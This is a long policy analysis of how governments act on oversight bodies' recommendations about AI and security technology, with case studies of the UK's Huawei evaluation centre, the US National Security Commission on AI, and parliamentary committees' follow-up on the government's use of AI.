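Some reports leave the government with nothing to answer about AI. In February 2025 the Australian intelligence committee published a review of agencies' spending and administration, which covered AI among other topics. The announcement, Parliament of Australia's *Committee reviews intelligence agencies’ use of AI and consultants*, contains no recommendation about AI. The chair, Senator Raff Ciccone, said that detailed information from the agencies had reassured members that the agencies were "carefully thinking about and planning for" the appropriate use of AI.

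The review covered the year to June 2023, which ended seven months after ChatGPT appeared, and it was about 20 months out of date when it came out. Jessup had already questioned the same six agencies in early 2024, so his findings were more recent and available earlier, and the committee's reassurance adds little to them. The committee's main contribution was to add AI to the subjects that agencies must be ready to discuss every year, which may make them more careful.

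In the United States, the executive has no general duty to answer recommendations from congressional committees. On 31 August 2026, after a year of bipartisan work, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) published a review of how the government had carried out the 9/11 Commission's advice. The committee also made 20 recommendations of its own.

Recommendation 11 is about "Black Swan" risks from AI, meaning rare events with extreme consequences. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), members argue as follows:

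1. The 9/11 Commission warned that terrorists might obtain nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons.
2. Since then, the government has tried to keep the necessary equipment and expertise away from them.
3. Frontier models may make it significantly easier for anyone, including terrorists, to plan more destructive attacks, because they can supply some of that expertise.
4. AI companies try to stop their models from giving such help, but the models are improving quickly and this kind of use is "difficult to fully control".

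The argument is cautious, and the claim about terrorists concerns what models might do, but the committee cites no test of how much a model helps a novice and does not estimate the risk. Its most relevant witness on AI, Benjamin Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University, told members that the technology was advancing faster than institutions were adapting, and that private companies held the most important information. If so, the obvious recommendation would be to give the government a right to that information. The committee instead asked the intelligence agencies, in recommendation 10, to share more threat reports with companies and listen to their concerns, which leaves companies free to decide what to tell the government.

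The committee concluded that there was "no single approach" to misuse, and that the agencies and policymakers must "carefully consider" how to prevent it. It named no agency, measure or deadline. Its advice on the agencies' own use of AI is more specific. Members want the agencies to adopt advanced AI faster, with rigorous testing, human oversight and privacy protections. They also want intelligence-sharing systems to use AI from trusted suppliers, and a study of whether AI could help reduce unnecessary classification. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee's Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* (2026) estimated that about a tenth of the report relates to AI and complained that the report contains little of substance, which is a fair criticism of what it offers on misuse.

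The committee's assessment of the 2004 recommendations is more useful than its new recommendations, because it can draw on 22 years of results. The commission proposed a National Counterterrorism Center in July 2004. President Bush created one by executive order on 27 August, and Congress put it into law later that year. The government had set up a smaller centre to pool information about terrorist threats a year before, so the commission sped up and enlarged an existing effort. Congress gave the centre less power than the commission wanted, since it cannot direct counter-terrorism operations.

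Creating the centre did not solve the problem either. In December 2009 a passenger tried to set off an explosive device on a plane approaching Detroit. Analysts at the CIA and the new centre had access to enough information about him to raise concern, but nobody put it together. The committee still considers the centre effective and argues that its successes stay secret. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it, and the committee is not a neutral judge because it has a continuing interest in the centre.

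The commission also advised Congress to give each intelligence committee control over the agencies' funding as well as their policies, which would have ended the split Zegart criticised between the intelligence committees and the appropriators. Congress has not done so in 22 years. The House committee calls this one of the most significant recommendations still open, but for now it asks only for closer relations with the appropriators. The executive created a new centre within weeks, but reforming Congress would have required members to take power from colleagues who did not want to give it up.

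This history suggests that action on AI may come through the annual bill that authorises the agencies' budgets. The House committee can put its own recommendations into that bill without waiting for the president to reply. The proposals on shared systems and classification could become clauses with deadlines. For the proposal on misuse, someone would first have to decide which agency must do what and whether AI companies must take part.

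## Counting how many recommendations are adopted

A single report and its reply may be unusual. A government could dismiss a committee's advice on AI while adopting most of what other committees propose. To find out how often governments do what review bodies recommend, researchers count recommendations across many reports, usually in these steps:

1. Choose the committees and the period, and list the recommendations in their reports, or in a sample of them.
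2. Code each recommendation for whom it addresses and how large a change it asks for.
3. Read the government response and code how far the government agreed, from full acceptance to outright rejection.
4. Some years later, look in laws, budgets and policy papers for signs that the government acted, and code that too.

Every step of the count requires judgement. One paragraph of a report may contain three requests, and a researcher must decide whether to count them as one recommendation or three. When a government supports a principle but promises nothing, one coder may record partial acceptance while another records a refusal. Careful researchers therefore have two people code some of the same recommendations separately and check how often they agree.

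### The main British count

The best-known British study is *Assessing the impact of parliamentary oversight committees*, by Meghan Benton and Meg Russell of the Constitution Unit at University College London, published online in 2012 and in print in 2013. It covers seven departmental select committees between 1997 and 2010. The project also included more than 50 interviews with people in Parliament and government, according to the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research.

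All select committees together probably published almost 1,500 inquiry reports in those years, containing almost 40,000 conclusions and recommendations. Only about 19,000 of these were aimed at central government. The difference matters because a conclusion that just criticises a minister leaves nothing to implement, and dividing the number of accepted recommendations by 40,000 instead of 19,000 would more than halve the calculated success rate.

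Benton and Russell found that governments accepted around two fifths of the recommendations at least in part, and that a similar share was at least partly implemented. The Civil Service World opinion article *The increasing importance of Parliamentary select committees* cites the two-fifths figure as evidence of how much committees matter to policy.

The overall rate means little without knowing what committees asked for. Around 20 per cent of recommendations concerned flagship policies, and around 40 per cent called for a small change or for existing policy to continue. Governments could have reached an overall rate of about 40 per cent by accepting only these small requests, but about a third of the recommendations for significant change also succeeded. The count cannot show whether ministers would have made the same changes anyway.

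Benton and Russell also argue that counting adopted recommendations misses much of a committee's influence. Committees bring evidence together, draw attention to neglected subjects and help settle disputes between departments. Officials also take more care when they expect to have to explain a decision to a committee. Benton and Russell call this effect "generating fear", and it can't be counted, as with the "green felt table" in Washington.

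The study has other limits. The Constitution Unit conducted it with House of Commons committee staff, who knew the material well but had an interest in showing that committees matter. The data end in 2010, when MPs began electing committee chairs instead of leaving the choice to party managers. Committees have since had far more publicity. The same opinion article reports that press mentions of the Home Affairs Committee rose from 302 in 2010 to 2,033 in 2012, though publicity is not evidence that ministers did what the committee wanted. None of the seven committees was the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), so it is uncertain whether two fifths is a good estimate for secret recommendations.

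Later researchers have mostly extended or supplemented the count. Caygill applied the approach to post-legislative scrutiny, in which a committee examines how an Act has worked in practice, and included the House of Lords. The Institute for Government's *Select committees under scrutiny* drew on more than 40 interviews and looked at three committees, including Defence, which had a particularly unproductive relationship with the Ministry of Defence. It advised committees to spend more time on "softer" influence and found that the Commons had no good system for learning what its committees achieved. A committee that doesn't ask departments which advice was useful may keep giving the kind that is easiest to accept.

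Comparing acceptance rates between committees is also risky. Brennan observes in *Analysing government responses to committee reports* that Australian Senate committees tend to choose more controversial subjects than House committees and criticise the government more. A lower Senate acceptance rate could therefore mean that its committees asked harder questions.

### Two committees with the same rate

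An invented example shows how an acceptance rate can mislead. Committees A and B each make ten recommendations about a ministry's use of AI. Committee A asks only for things the ministry had already planned. The ministry has since cancelled four of those plans to save money, so it rejects those four recommendations and accepts the other six. Committee B asks only for things the ministry had not planned. The ministry also accepts six of these, and later carries out three.

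| | Committee A | Committee B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 10 | 10 |
| Accepted | 6 | 6 |
| Accepted and carried out | 6 | 3 |
| Carried out, and not already planned | 0 | 3 |

Both committees have an acceptance rate of 60 per cent. Committee A has a higher implementation rate than Committee B, 60 per cent against 30, because the ministry was already doing what Committee A recommended, so only Committee B changed anything.

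Coding the size of each request doesn't solve this problem, since a ministry may already be planning a very large change. Earlier strategies and other dated documents help show what was already planned, but ministries don't announce all their plans. A ministry may also adopt a plan because it knows an inquiry is coming, and a researcher who sees that the plan came first would wrongly deny the committee credit. Committee A might deserve some credit too, if its support made the six surviving plans harder to cancel.

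### Agreed in 2025, late in 2026

The gap between accepting recommendations and implementing them is easiest to see in the government's replies to the Public Accounts Committee, a Commons committee that examines whether departments spend money well. In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*, the government records whether it agrees with each recommendation and, separately, its target date for implementing it.

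The Public Accounts Committee's inquiry *Use of AI in Government* (2024) led to a report on 26 March 2025, and the government replied in Treasury minutes that July and September. On 21 May 2026 the committee published an update that Emran Mian, the permanent secretary of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had sent three days earlier. The dates in the table come from *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary on Beyond the Vote, a website that follows parliamentary business.

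| Recommendation | Original date | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the cost of outdated computer systems | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Track money meant for replacing them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Address the shortage of digital skills | March 2026 | "Completed" on 11 May |
| Improve how departments buy AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Put digital leaders on departments' boards and report on their work (two recommendations) | June 2026 | December 2026 |

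Four of the six recommendations had missed their original dates, and the department had changed the dates of the other two before they fell due. The department still says it "remains committed to delivering the recommendations in the report in full", so counting only the recommendations it agreed to would not show the missed or changed dates.

Mian gave reasons for the delays, including reorganisation and the time needed to find staff and money, and some of them may be good. The date for tracking money had already slipped once, from January to May, and PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025) reported that the Government Digital Service and the Treasury wanted "a more ambitious and rigorous regime". A better system could be worth a delay of a few months. But departments were already spending the money that the system was supposed to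 track, and a second delay to the same recommendation makes the explanation less convincing.

On buying AI, the department pointed out that its purchasing system now gave access to 598 suppliers, around 85 per cent of them small or medium-sized firms. These figures measure who may sell to the government, but not how many small firms win contracts or whether departments buy better AI as a result.

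### Who decides that a recommendation is finished

The recommendation on digital skills is the most revealing because the department had marked it complete. It did so after Mian wrote to the committee on 11 May with a plan to raise the share of digital, data and cyber staff in the civil service from about 5 per cent to 10 per cent by 2030. The measures included 2,000 apprenticeships and a pay framework that 36 organisations had adopted, according to Beyond the Vote.

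The committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, was not satisfied and followed up in June with a *Letter from the Chair to the Permanent Secretary* (2026). In his reply of 14 July, on the UK Parliament website, Mian promised a workforce strategy, new training programmes and regular performance reviews. He also admitted that "we do not have clear AI demand forecasts". The 10 per cent target therefore covers digital staff in general, and the department can't yet tell how many AI specialists the government will need. Mian planned to publish detailed performance data once it was "sufficiently mature", but gave no date. Until then, he would report through the government's digital roadmap. In a March letter, also published by UK Parliament, Clifton-Brown had complained that this roadmap was "short on detail" about how and by when its measures would raise productivity.

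The same disagreement arose over the committee's June 2025 report on the government's dealings with digital technology suppliers. The departments marked six of its recommendations closed in May 2026. In Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026), a summary of the committee's answer, members doubt that the departments had fully implemented several of them. Both sides could be looking at the same facts, with officials treating a recommendation as finished when they have set up a process and members waiting for the result. According to HM Treasury, the government also recorded a recommendation to the Ministry of Defence as implemented in March 2026, after the ministry wrote to the committee and changed some of its procedures. That judgement may be fair, but the government was assessing its own work.

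The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has its own auditors decide whether a recommendation has been implemented. They list each recommendation as open until they are satisfied that the agency has acted or conclude that it won't. In 2023, for example, the GAO recommended that the Defense Department and the military services write guidance on buying AI. The department agreed with all four recommendations, but under the GAO's rules agreement alone does not close them. The GAO also publishes the share of recommendations that agencies have implemented within four years. Its target is 80 per cent, and the share has mostly been between 70 and 80 per cent over the past decade.

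The GAO rate is about twice the one Benton and Russell found, but this does not show that auditors have twice the influence. The GAO mostly asks for specific administrative changes, while a committee may ask for a new law. The GAO also has four years to keep asking. A published target may encourage its staff to keep following up, or to prefer recommendations that agencies will accept. The series also covers little of the most secret work, because a 2011 intelligence directive generally reserves review of the intelligence agencies' core activities for the congressional intelligence committees.

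Canada's NSIRA has a right to see information that the GAO often cannot. Its recommendations are not binding, but agencies give it responses and implementation plans, and it tracks their progress. Ministers receive the classified review. An annual public report contains summaries, recommendations and the agencies' responses, so outsiders can count how many of the published recommendations agencies accepted. Checking implementation is harder because the evidence is usually in the agencies' files.

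NSIRA sometimes measures what agencies do, which can be better evidence than counting their promises. The law requires it to review each year how departments share information about threats to Canada's security. Its reviewers randomly sampled 250 disclosures from the immigration department to the domestic security service in 2024. They found that a new process separating basic from advanced requests had reduced the amount of unnecessary personal information disclosed. But the number of disclosures rose from 194 in 2023 to 770 in 2024, partly because the two bodies began using a different law for sharing that already took place. Each disclosure may have become less intrusive while the total intrusion grew, which a researcher who recorded only the improved process would have missed.

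British committees could also bring in independent experts, as the Commons health committee did when it set up a panel to rate the government's progress on its commitments. *Enhancing the Scrutiny Role of Select Committees* (Peckham, Dacre and colleagues, 2022) describes the panel and notes that assessors usually pay little attention to the quality of commitments. Experts who assessed quality as well as delivery would notice if a department met its commitments by making only easy ones.

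### Asking the overseers

Surveys can cover some of what recommendations leave out, such as whether reviewers have the staff and skills to find faults. GUARDINT, a research project on intelligence oversight in Britain, France and Germany, surveyed people who work in review bodies and outside watchdogs, such as journalists and campaign groups. It also produced an Intelligence Oversight Index for comparing countries. Such surveys are good evidence of what overseers believe they lack, but weaker evidence of how well oversight works, because few people do this work, those with strong complaints may be more likely to answer, and reviewers who want a larger budget have a reason to describe the present one as too small. Overseers may also be unaware of technical questions they have failed to ask.

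Figures on staff time help check such opinions. Bernard Silverman, then chair of the Technology Advisory Panel, put its resources at "around one person-year in total" in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, which is in GUARDINT's online collection of oversight documents. By 2025 the panel members' contracts totalled a little over half a working year. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but they suggest that the panel's time did not grow as the agencies adopted AI.

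Silverman also wrote that IPCO had "accepted and welcomed" the panel's advice, including advice it had not asked for. That implies an acceptance rate of 100 per cent, but the rate describes acceptance by IPCO, not by the agencies, and the public can't see most of the advice.

### What outsiders can count in secret reports

When a report is closed, like the ISC's on cloud technologies, the public can sometimes tell how long the government took to respond but not how many recommendations it accepted. Even when a committee publishes most of a report, outsiders can't count any recommendation it removed entirely for security reasons.

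The ISC could publish the number of recommendations in each closed report and, a year later, how many the government had accepted and carried out. Those numbers would reveal very little to a hostile state. The committee would also have to state how many recommendations asked for something new, since the government could otherwise get a high adoption rate the way it did with Committee A. The public would still have to trust how the committee classified the recommendations, but the committee would have a written list of promises to check when its members and staff change.

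## Huawei and the US AI commission: two cases followed from report to law

Counting recommendations shows how often governments agree with review bodies, but not why a government acted in a particular case. Finding out why requires following one recommendation for years and checking at each step what else was pushing ministers toward the same decision. Two reviews of security technology have left enough public documents to try this, one of equipment that the Chinese company Huawei sold to British telephone companies and the other by an American commission on AI.

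### How Huawei entered the British network

In 2003 BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, invited bids for a £10 billion project to rebuild its network and told officials that Huawei was interested. *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), describes how officials responded. The Cabinet Office first told the committee that the government had no legal means of stopping BT, but later acknowledged that the Telecommunications Act 1984 gave ministers that power. Officials had feared damage to trade and diplomacy, and a compensation claim from BT for hundreds of millions of pounds. In 2004 a senior official wrote to BT that the decision was a commercial one for the company.

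In March 2005 a government security body advised that telecoms firms "should not use an untrusted supplier's equipment". BT gave Huawei the contract that December. Ministers first learned of the security concerns in January 2006, when the Home Secretary had to approve help for BT to monitor Huawei's work. The trade secretary, Patricia Hewitt, had discussed only the contract's effect on competition with BT, and officials did not take the chance to mention security.

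Huawei then won business with other British networks. In 2010 the government persuaded the company to open, and pay for, a Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Its staff, who all had British security clearance, examined Huawei's software for weaknesses. The committee had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre, but discovered that the staff were Huawei employees. Huawei did not begin releasing all the code the staff needed until March 2012, and two of the five British companies that used its products did not use the centre.

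The committee objected to "Huawei effectively policing themselves" and recommended that GCHQ employ the centre's staff. Failing that, it wanted GCHQ to audit the centre's work and the government to help choose the staff. The government replied about six weeks later in its *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee’s Report of Session 2013-14* (2013). It accepted that officials should have told ministers about the BT contract, but maintained that there had been improvements since. It also agreed to a review of the centre by the National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch.

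Darroch published a summary of his review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), that December. He rejected staffing the centre with GCHQ employees because Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would complicate access for anyone outside the company. Taxpayers might also face liabilities if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and its customers. But he wanted GCHQ to lead hiring of senior staff, and he proposed an Oversight Board with a GCHQ chair and a Huawei deputy chair. The board began work in early 2014.

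The committee therefore got a version of its fallback option, and the documents show unusually clearly that its own request led to this. The board's terms of reference name Darroch's recommendation as its origin, and Darroch carried out his review because the committee had asked for one. The government had no public plan for such a board beforehand. It had expressed confidence in the existing arrangements in its July reply, and Darroch judged that the centre was working effectively.

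### What "limited assurance" meant

The Oversight Board's job was to tell the National Security Adviser each year whether the centre was independent and competent, and whether Britain was managing the risks from Huawei's equipment. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that those risks had been "sufficiently mitigated", as did the board's other reports up to 2017. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) said for the first time that the board could give "only limited assurance" of this, although it had found no sabotage.

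The centre's main problem was that it could not prove it was inspecting the right software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the file a machine runs. The centre read Huawei's source code, but the telephone networks ran binaries that Huawei had compiled in China. To show that those binaries came from the source code it had read, the centre had to compile the code itself and get an equivalent binary.

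The centre usually couldn't confirm that the code it reviewed matched the software in use. Huawei compiled its software on machines that still held files from earlier projects, and used outdated tools, some of which could produce a different result each time. By mid-2018, engineers had made one of four test products compile repeatably, but no British network could install that version because it depended on other software that the networks did not have. The centre could have spent months reading code that differed from the code in use. An inspector who tests an intelligence agency's AI model similarly needs proof that analysts use the same version with the same settings.

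The board described the other faults in detail in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019):

- Many products ran on an old operating system, made by another company, in which all programs shared one area of memory. An attacker who broke into one program could compromise everything else on the same system.
- The software for one type of mobile base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had only six full copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known weaknesses, some dating back to 2006.
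- On a circuit board that handled outside traffic in that base station, about 11 per cent of the direct calls to one family of memory-copying functions used unsafe versions. In places, programmers had given an unsafe function a safe function's name. The board suspected that some developers were "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

These defects came from bad engineering, and any capable attacker could exploit them. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises on network security, did not believe they resulted from interference by the Chinese state. The board's findings therefore related only indirectly to the political debate, which was mostly about Chinese espionage.

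The findings are stronger evidence than most of what reviewers have published about AI, because engineers had examined the code. A Huawei executive was the board's deputy chair, and the members agreed the report unanimously. Auditors from Ernst & Young also found no major concerns about the evaluation centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. But the chair was the head of the NCSC, which had designed the policy of managing the risk and had a reason to defend it. The NCSC argued that finding so many faults showed "the model working properly".

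The evaluation centre had described many of the same problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected its findings. In response to the later criticism, Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, which the oversight board called "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) recorded sustained progress on specific faults during 2020 but no overall improvement. Huawei wanted to keep its British customers, so the board got it to make some repairs despite having no legal power over it, but the software did not reach the quality the board wanted.

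### From a cap to a ban

On 28 January 2020 the government decided that Huawei could help build Britain's 5G mobile networks, but barred it from the most sensitive parts and limited it to 35 per cent of the rest. On 14 July ministers reversed this decision. They banned the purchase of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and told operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The Telecommunications (Security) Act followed in November 2021.

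Years of scrutiny may have helped lead to the ban, and the January decision gives this view some support. In advice published that day, the NCSC cited the Oversight Board's findings of 2018 and 2019 among its reasons for considering Huawei a high-risk supplier. It also cited Huawei's large market share and the Chinese law that can require companies to help the intelligence services.

The other reading is that the United States decided the matter. In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on a list of companies that American firms could not supply without a licence. On 15 May 2020 it also restricted foreign manufacturers' use of American technology to make chips for Huawei. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other chips, and the NCSC advised that it could no longer be confident of managing the risk from Huawei's future equipment. Ministers gave this as their reason for the July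 decision.

The timing favours the second reading. By January 2020 ministers had known about the limited assurance for 18 months, and they still let Huawei in. By July American policy had changed, while the Oversight Board's public findings had not. Australia had no evaluation centre when it barred Huawei from its 5G networks in August 2018, so a government could reach a ban without this kind of scrutiny.

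But the sanctions may not have been the only reason for the reversal. In March 2020, before the chip rule, 38 Conservative members of Parliament voted against their own government to try to force Huawei out, and relations with China worsened during the pandemic and over Hong Kong. The sanctions gave ministers a technical reason to make a change that many in their party already wanted, without admitting that the January decision had been wrong.

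The evaluation work also affected how much the sanctions damaged British policy. In 2019 the board had explained that even limited assurance was possible only because the centre understood the defects in equipment already in Britain, and it warned that new products would be harder to manage. When the sanctions forced Huawei to redesign its products, much of that knowledge would no longer apply. The NCSC could explain this because the evaluation centre had spent ten years learning how Huawei wrote its software.

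The British reports may also have influenced American officials. The law firm Skadden, in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), judged that the 2019 findings supported those officials' concerns with significant technical detail. If so, the British reports helped the American campaign that later overturned British policy. But American officials were already pressing allies to exclude Huawei when the 2019 report came out, so it can't have started that campaign.

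The 2021 Act has a longer British history than the ban. It places security duties on all telecoms companies, which Ofcom enforces, and lets ministers restrict a named supplier's equipment. In 2013 the ISC called the government's existing powers "ineffective" and asked it to clarify what further powers ministers needed. The government replied that it already had a number of measures and kept them under review. In July 2019, ten months before the chip rule, a government review of telecoms supply chains proposed both the new duties and stronger powers over suppliers. A researcher who coded only the 2013 reply would have recorded little success for the committee, yet Parliament passed the kind of law it wanted eight years later. The committee can claim to have identified the gap early, but the documents do not show that its report caused ministers to act.

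| Step | What reviewers contributed | What else was pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation centre, 2010 | Nothing visible in public documents | Huawei's growing British business |
| Oversight Board, 2014 | The ISC's request for outside control | No other cause is visible |
| 35 per cent cap, January 2020 | The board's findings of poor engineering | American pressure, Chinese law, the cost of excluding Huawei |
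| Removal by 2027, July 2020 | The knowledge that showed what a redesign would mean | The chip sanctions and the Conservative rebellion |
| Telecommunications (Security) Act, 2021 | The ISC's early complaint about weak powers | The 2019 supply-chain review and the decision to remove Huawei |

In October 2022 ministers used the Act to give 35 telecoms companies legally binding directions, which kept the 2027 deadline for removing Huawei from 5G.

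### A commission that wrote its own clauses

The American defence act that President Trump signed on 13 August 2018 restricted federal purchases of Huawei equipment and created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New "Commission on AI"* (2018), the commission had to review advances in AI and report to Congress and the administration within six months. Congress later gave it more time, and the commission delivered its final report in March 2021 and closed that October.

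The commission had 15 members. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chair. The commission studied policy, drawing on its members' knowledge of government, universities and business. It did not test AI systems as the evaluation centre tested Huawei's equipment.

The commission's staff wrote legal text as well as advice. Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, and *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes it as one of the few bills that must pass. A clause that would fail by itself can become law as part of it. During 2020 the commission sent Congress batches of recommendations, many with draft clauses, timed for the next act. At one meeting that year it approved 35 recommendations unanimously, according to Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations*.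 After the final report, its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, told Defense Daily that the commission would spend six months pushing for "low-hanging fruit" and for specific proposals in the next act.

The commission also had sponsors in Congress. Representatives Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik, a Democrat and a Republican, led the House subcommittee on military technology and had pushed for the commission's creation. In MeriTalk's *Reps. Langevin, Stefanik Incorporating AI Recommendations, Growing Workforce in FY 2022 NDAA*, Stefanik said that they had put many of its recommendations into the previous year's defense authorization act. In 2021 the House Armed Services Committee adopted 11 of their amendments by voice vote, according to Langevin's statement in Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. Both had an interest in claiming success,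 but Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC’s FY ‘22 NDAA* confirms that the provisions came directly from the commission. Amendments adopted in committee can still be dropped before the bill becomes law.

The table follows some of the main recommendations.

| Recommendation | What Congress or the president did | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| The head of the Pentagon's AI centre should report to the deputy defence secretary | Congress put this into the defence act for 2021 | The Pentagon merged the centre into a larger office in 2022, and in August 2025 placed that office under a lower-ranking official |
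| Give university researchers access to computing power and data for AI | The same act set up a task force to plan it | The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024 |
| Subsidise American chip factories, with a 40 per cent tax credit | The CHIPS and Science Act 2022 provided $39 billion and a 25 per cent credit | Congress raised the credit to 35 per cent in 2025 |
| Affirm that only people can order the use of nuclear weapons | The Biden administration put this into its nuclear strategy in 2022 | Presidents Biden and Xi stated the same principle together in November 2024 |
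| Create a White House council on technology competition, led by the vice-president | Congress did not enact it | President Biden did not set one up |
| Open a digital service academy to train civilian specialists for government | Congress did not enact it | No academy has opened |
| Make it easier for foreign AI experts to stay | Congress did not enact it | In September 2025 President Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas for skilled workers |
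| Raise civilian spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 | Congress has provided far less | |

The commission had the most success with changes inside the Pentagon, which the armed services committees could make in their own bill. Other committees control immigration and research budgets, and there Langevin and Stefanik had less influence and draft clauses were less useful. The change to the reporting line for the Pentagon's AI centre is the best evidence that the drafting worked, because few people outside defence were asking for it. The Pentagon has since partly undone that change, so a count that ended in 2021 would have recorded it as fully implemented.

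The chip subsidies are weaker evidence of the commission's influence. Senators introduced a bill for them in June 2020, nine months before the final report, and the worldwide chip shortage in 2021 was a stronger argument for them than any commission could make. Stanford University was also lobbying for the research computing scheme, and the United States already kept people in charge of its nuclear weapons in practice.

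*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), a newsletter's summary of a Wired article, gives the most impressive count of the commission's success, reporting that its recommendations were "enshrined in over 190 laws" in 2021 alone. This cannot be a count of laws, because Congress passed fewer than 100 of any kind that year. The figure may count separate clauses or bills.

Congress did provide for some follow-up. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247* records that the act required the Pentagon to report on the commission's recommendations and on the activities and money it devoted to them. Schmidt also set up a private organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project, headed by Bajraktari, to continue the commission's work. Schmidt's wealth gave the commission a means of follow-up that most temporary commissions lack, but the public has no more right to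 know what his organisation does than it has with any other charity.

### Industry members and closed meetings

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* lists among the commission's members Safra Catz, then head of Oracle; Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Andrew Moore of Google. All four companies sell cloud computing, and the commission recommended that the Pentagon buy more of it. Wired's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021) describes a Pentagon platform for AI projects that would use "a pool of vetted cloud companies", and a push to use commercial AI for administrative work.

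Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defended the result in the same article as a "very concrete, strategic plan for US technology policy". The commission's defenders can also point out that the people who understood the most advanced AI worked for these companies, so a commission without them would have known less. That is a good reason to hear from them as witnesses but a weaker one for letting them vote on what the government should buy, especially when the commission's staff then turned the recommendations into draft law. Some recommendations, such as the one about who the Pentagon's AI chief should report to, offered the companies little direct benefit, so self-interest does not explain the whole report.

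Secrecy made the problem harder to judge. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complains that the commission held no public meetings in its first year. EPIC began asking for records in February 2019 and sued that September. The government argued that the commission was not subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request an agency's existing documents. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled in December that it was. According to EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019), he compared the government's invitation not to read the law literally to "a stranger offering candy to a child".

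EPIC also relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers. In *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), McFadden ruled on 1 June that one body could be subject to both laws. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020), he applied the Federal Advisory Committee Act because the commission's members were not federal employees.

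EPIC and the commission settled in July 2021. By EPIC's account, the commission had by then held public meetings and handed over thousands of pages. But the ruling on meetings came two months after the commission sent Congress its first batch of recommendations for 2020, so the public could watch the members approve the final report but not the discussions that shaped the first draft clauses.

### What separates the two cases

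| | Huawei in Britain | The American AI commission |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the technology | The centre read source code and tested products | Members and staff studied policy and did not test systems |
| Duration | The centre opened in 2010, and the board has reported since 2015 | Just over three years |
| Ties to the supplier | Huawei paid the evaluators and had a seat on the board | Some members worked for companies that sell AI and cloud services |
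| Control over the legal text | Ministers wrote the law | The commission drafted clauses, and two allies in Congress sponsored them |
| Outside shock | American sanctions | Rivalry with China throughout, and the chip shortage of 2021 |

The body that inspected the technology most closely had less direct influence on law than the one that inspected none. These two cases cannot show why, because they differ in every row of the table, as well as in country and subject. They are also well known because action followed. Many other inquiries found faults or drafted clauses without result, and a study that chose only successes would miss them.

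Comparisons within each case are more reliable. Between 2018 and January 2020, British ministers had damaging findings about Huawei and chose a cap. After the chip sanctions, with the same supplier and the same findings, they chose removal. In the American case, the commission used the same drafting method for every subject, but its clauses on the Pentagon did better than those on immigration. Both comparisons suggest that expert findings and ready-made text need someone in power who already wants to act or is forced to by events.

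Supplier ties are harder to assess because the two bodies handled them so differently. Huawei employees produced the most damaging public criticism of Huawei's engineering, working under a GCHQ chair, with outside auditors checking their independence every year. The AI commission relied mainly on its members' ethics obligations and met in private for its first year. Neither case shows whether the advice on cloud computing would have differed with other members.

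A third case could help with the question about drafting. Congress created a similar commission on biotechnology in the defence act for 2022, and CNAS's *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021) called it the act's most consequential technology provision. The commission delivered its main report in April 2025, so researchers can now compare its draft clauses with later defence acts and see whether those on the Pentagon are again enacted most often.

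## How the review bodies of allied countries work together

Engineers at the evaluation centre in Banbury could examine Huawei's equipment because British companies were using it in Britain. But when intelligence agencies share data and tools with agencies abroad, no single reviewer can see the whole system. One country's agency may collect phone records, another's may analyse them with software, and a third's may act on the result. Each inspector-general has authority over only their own country's agency.

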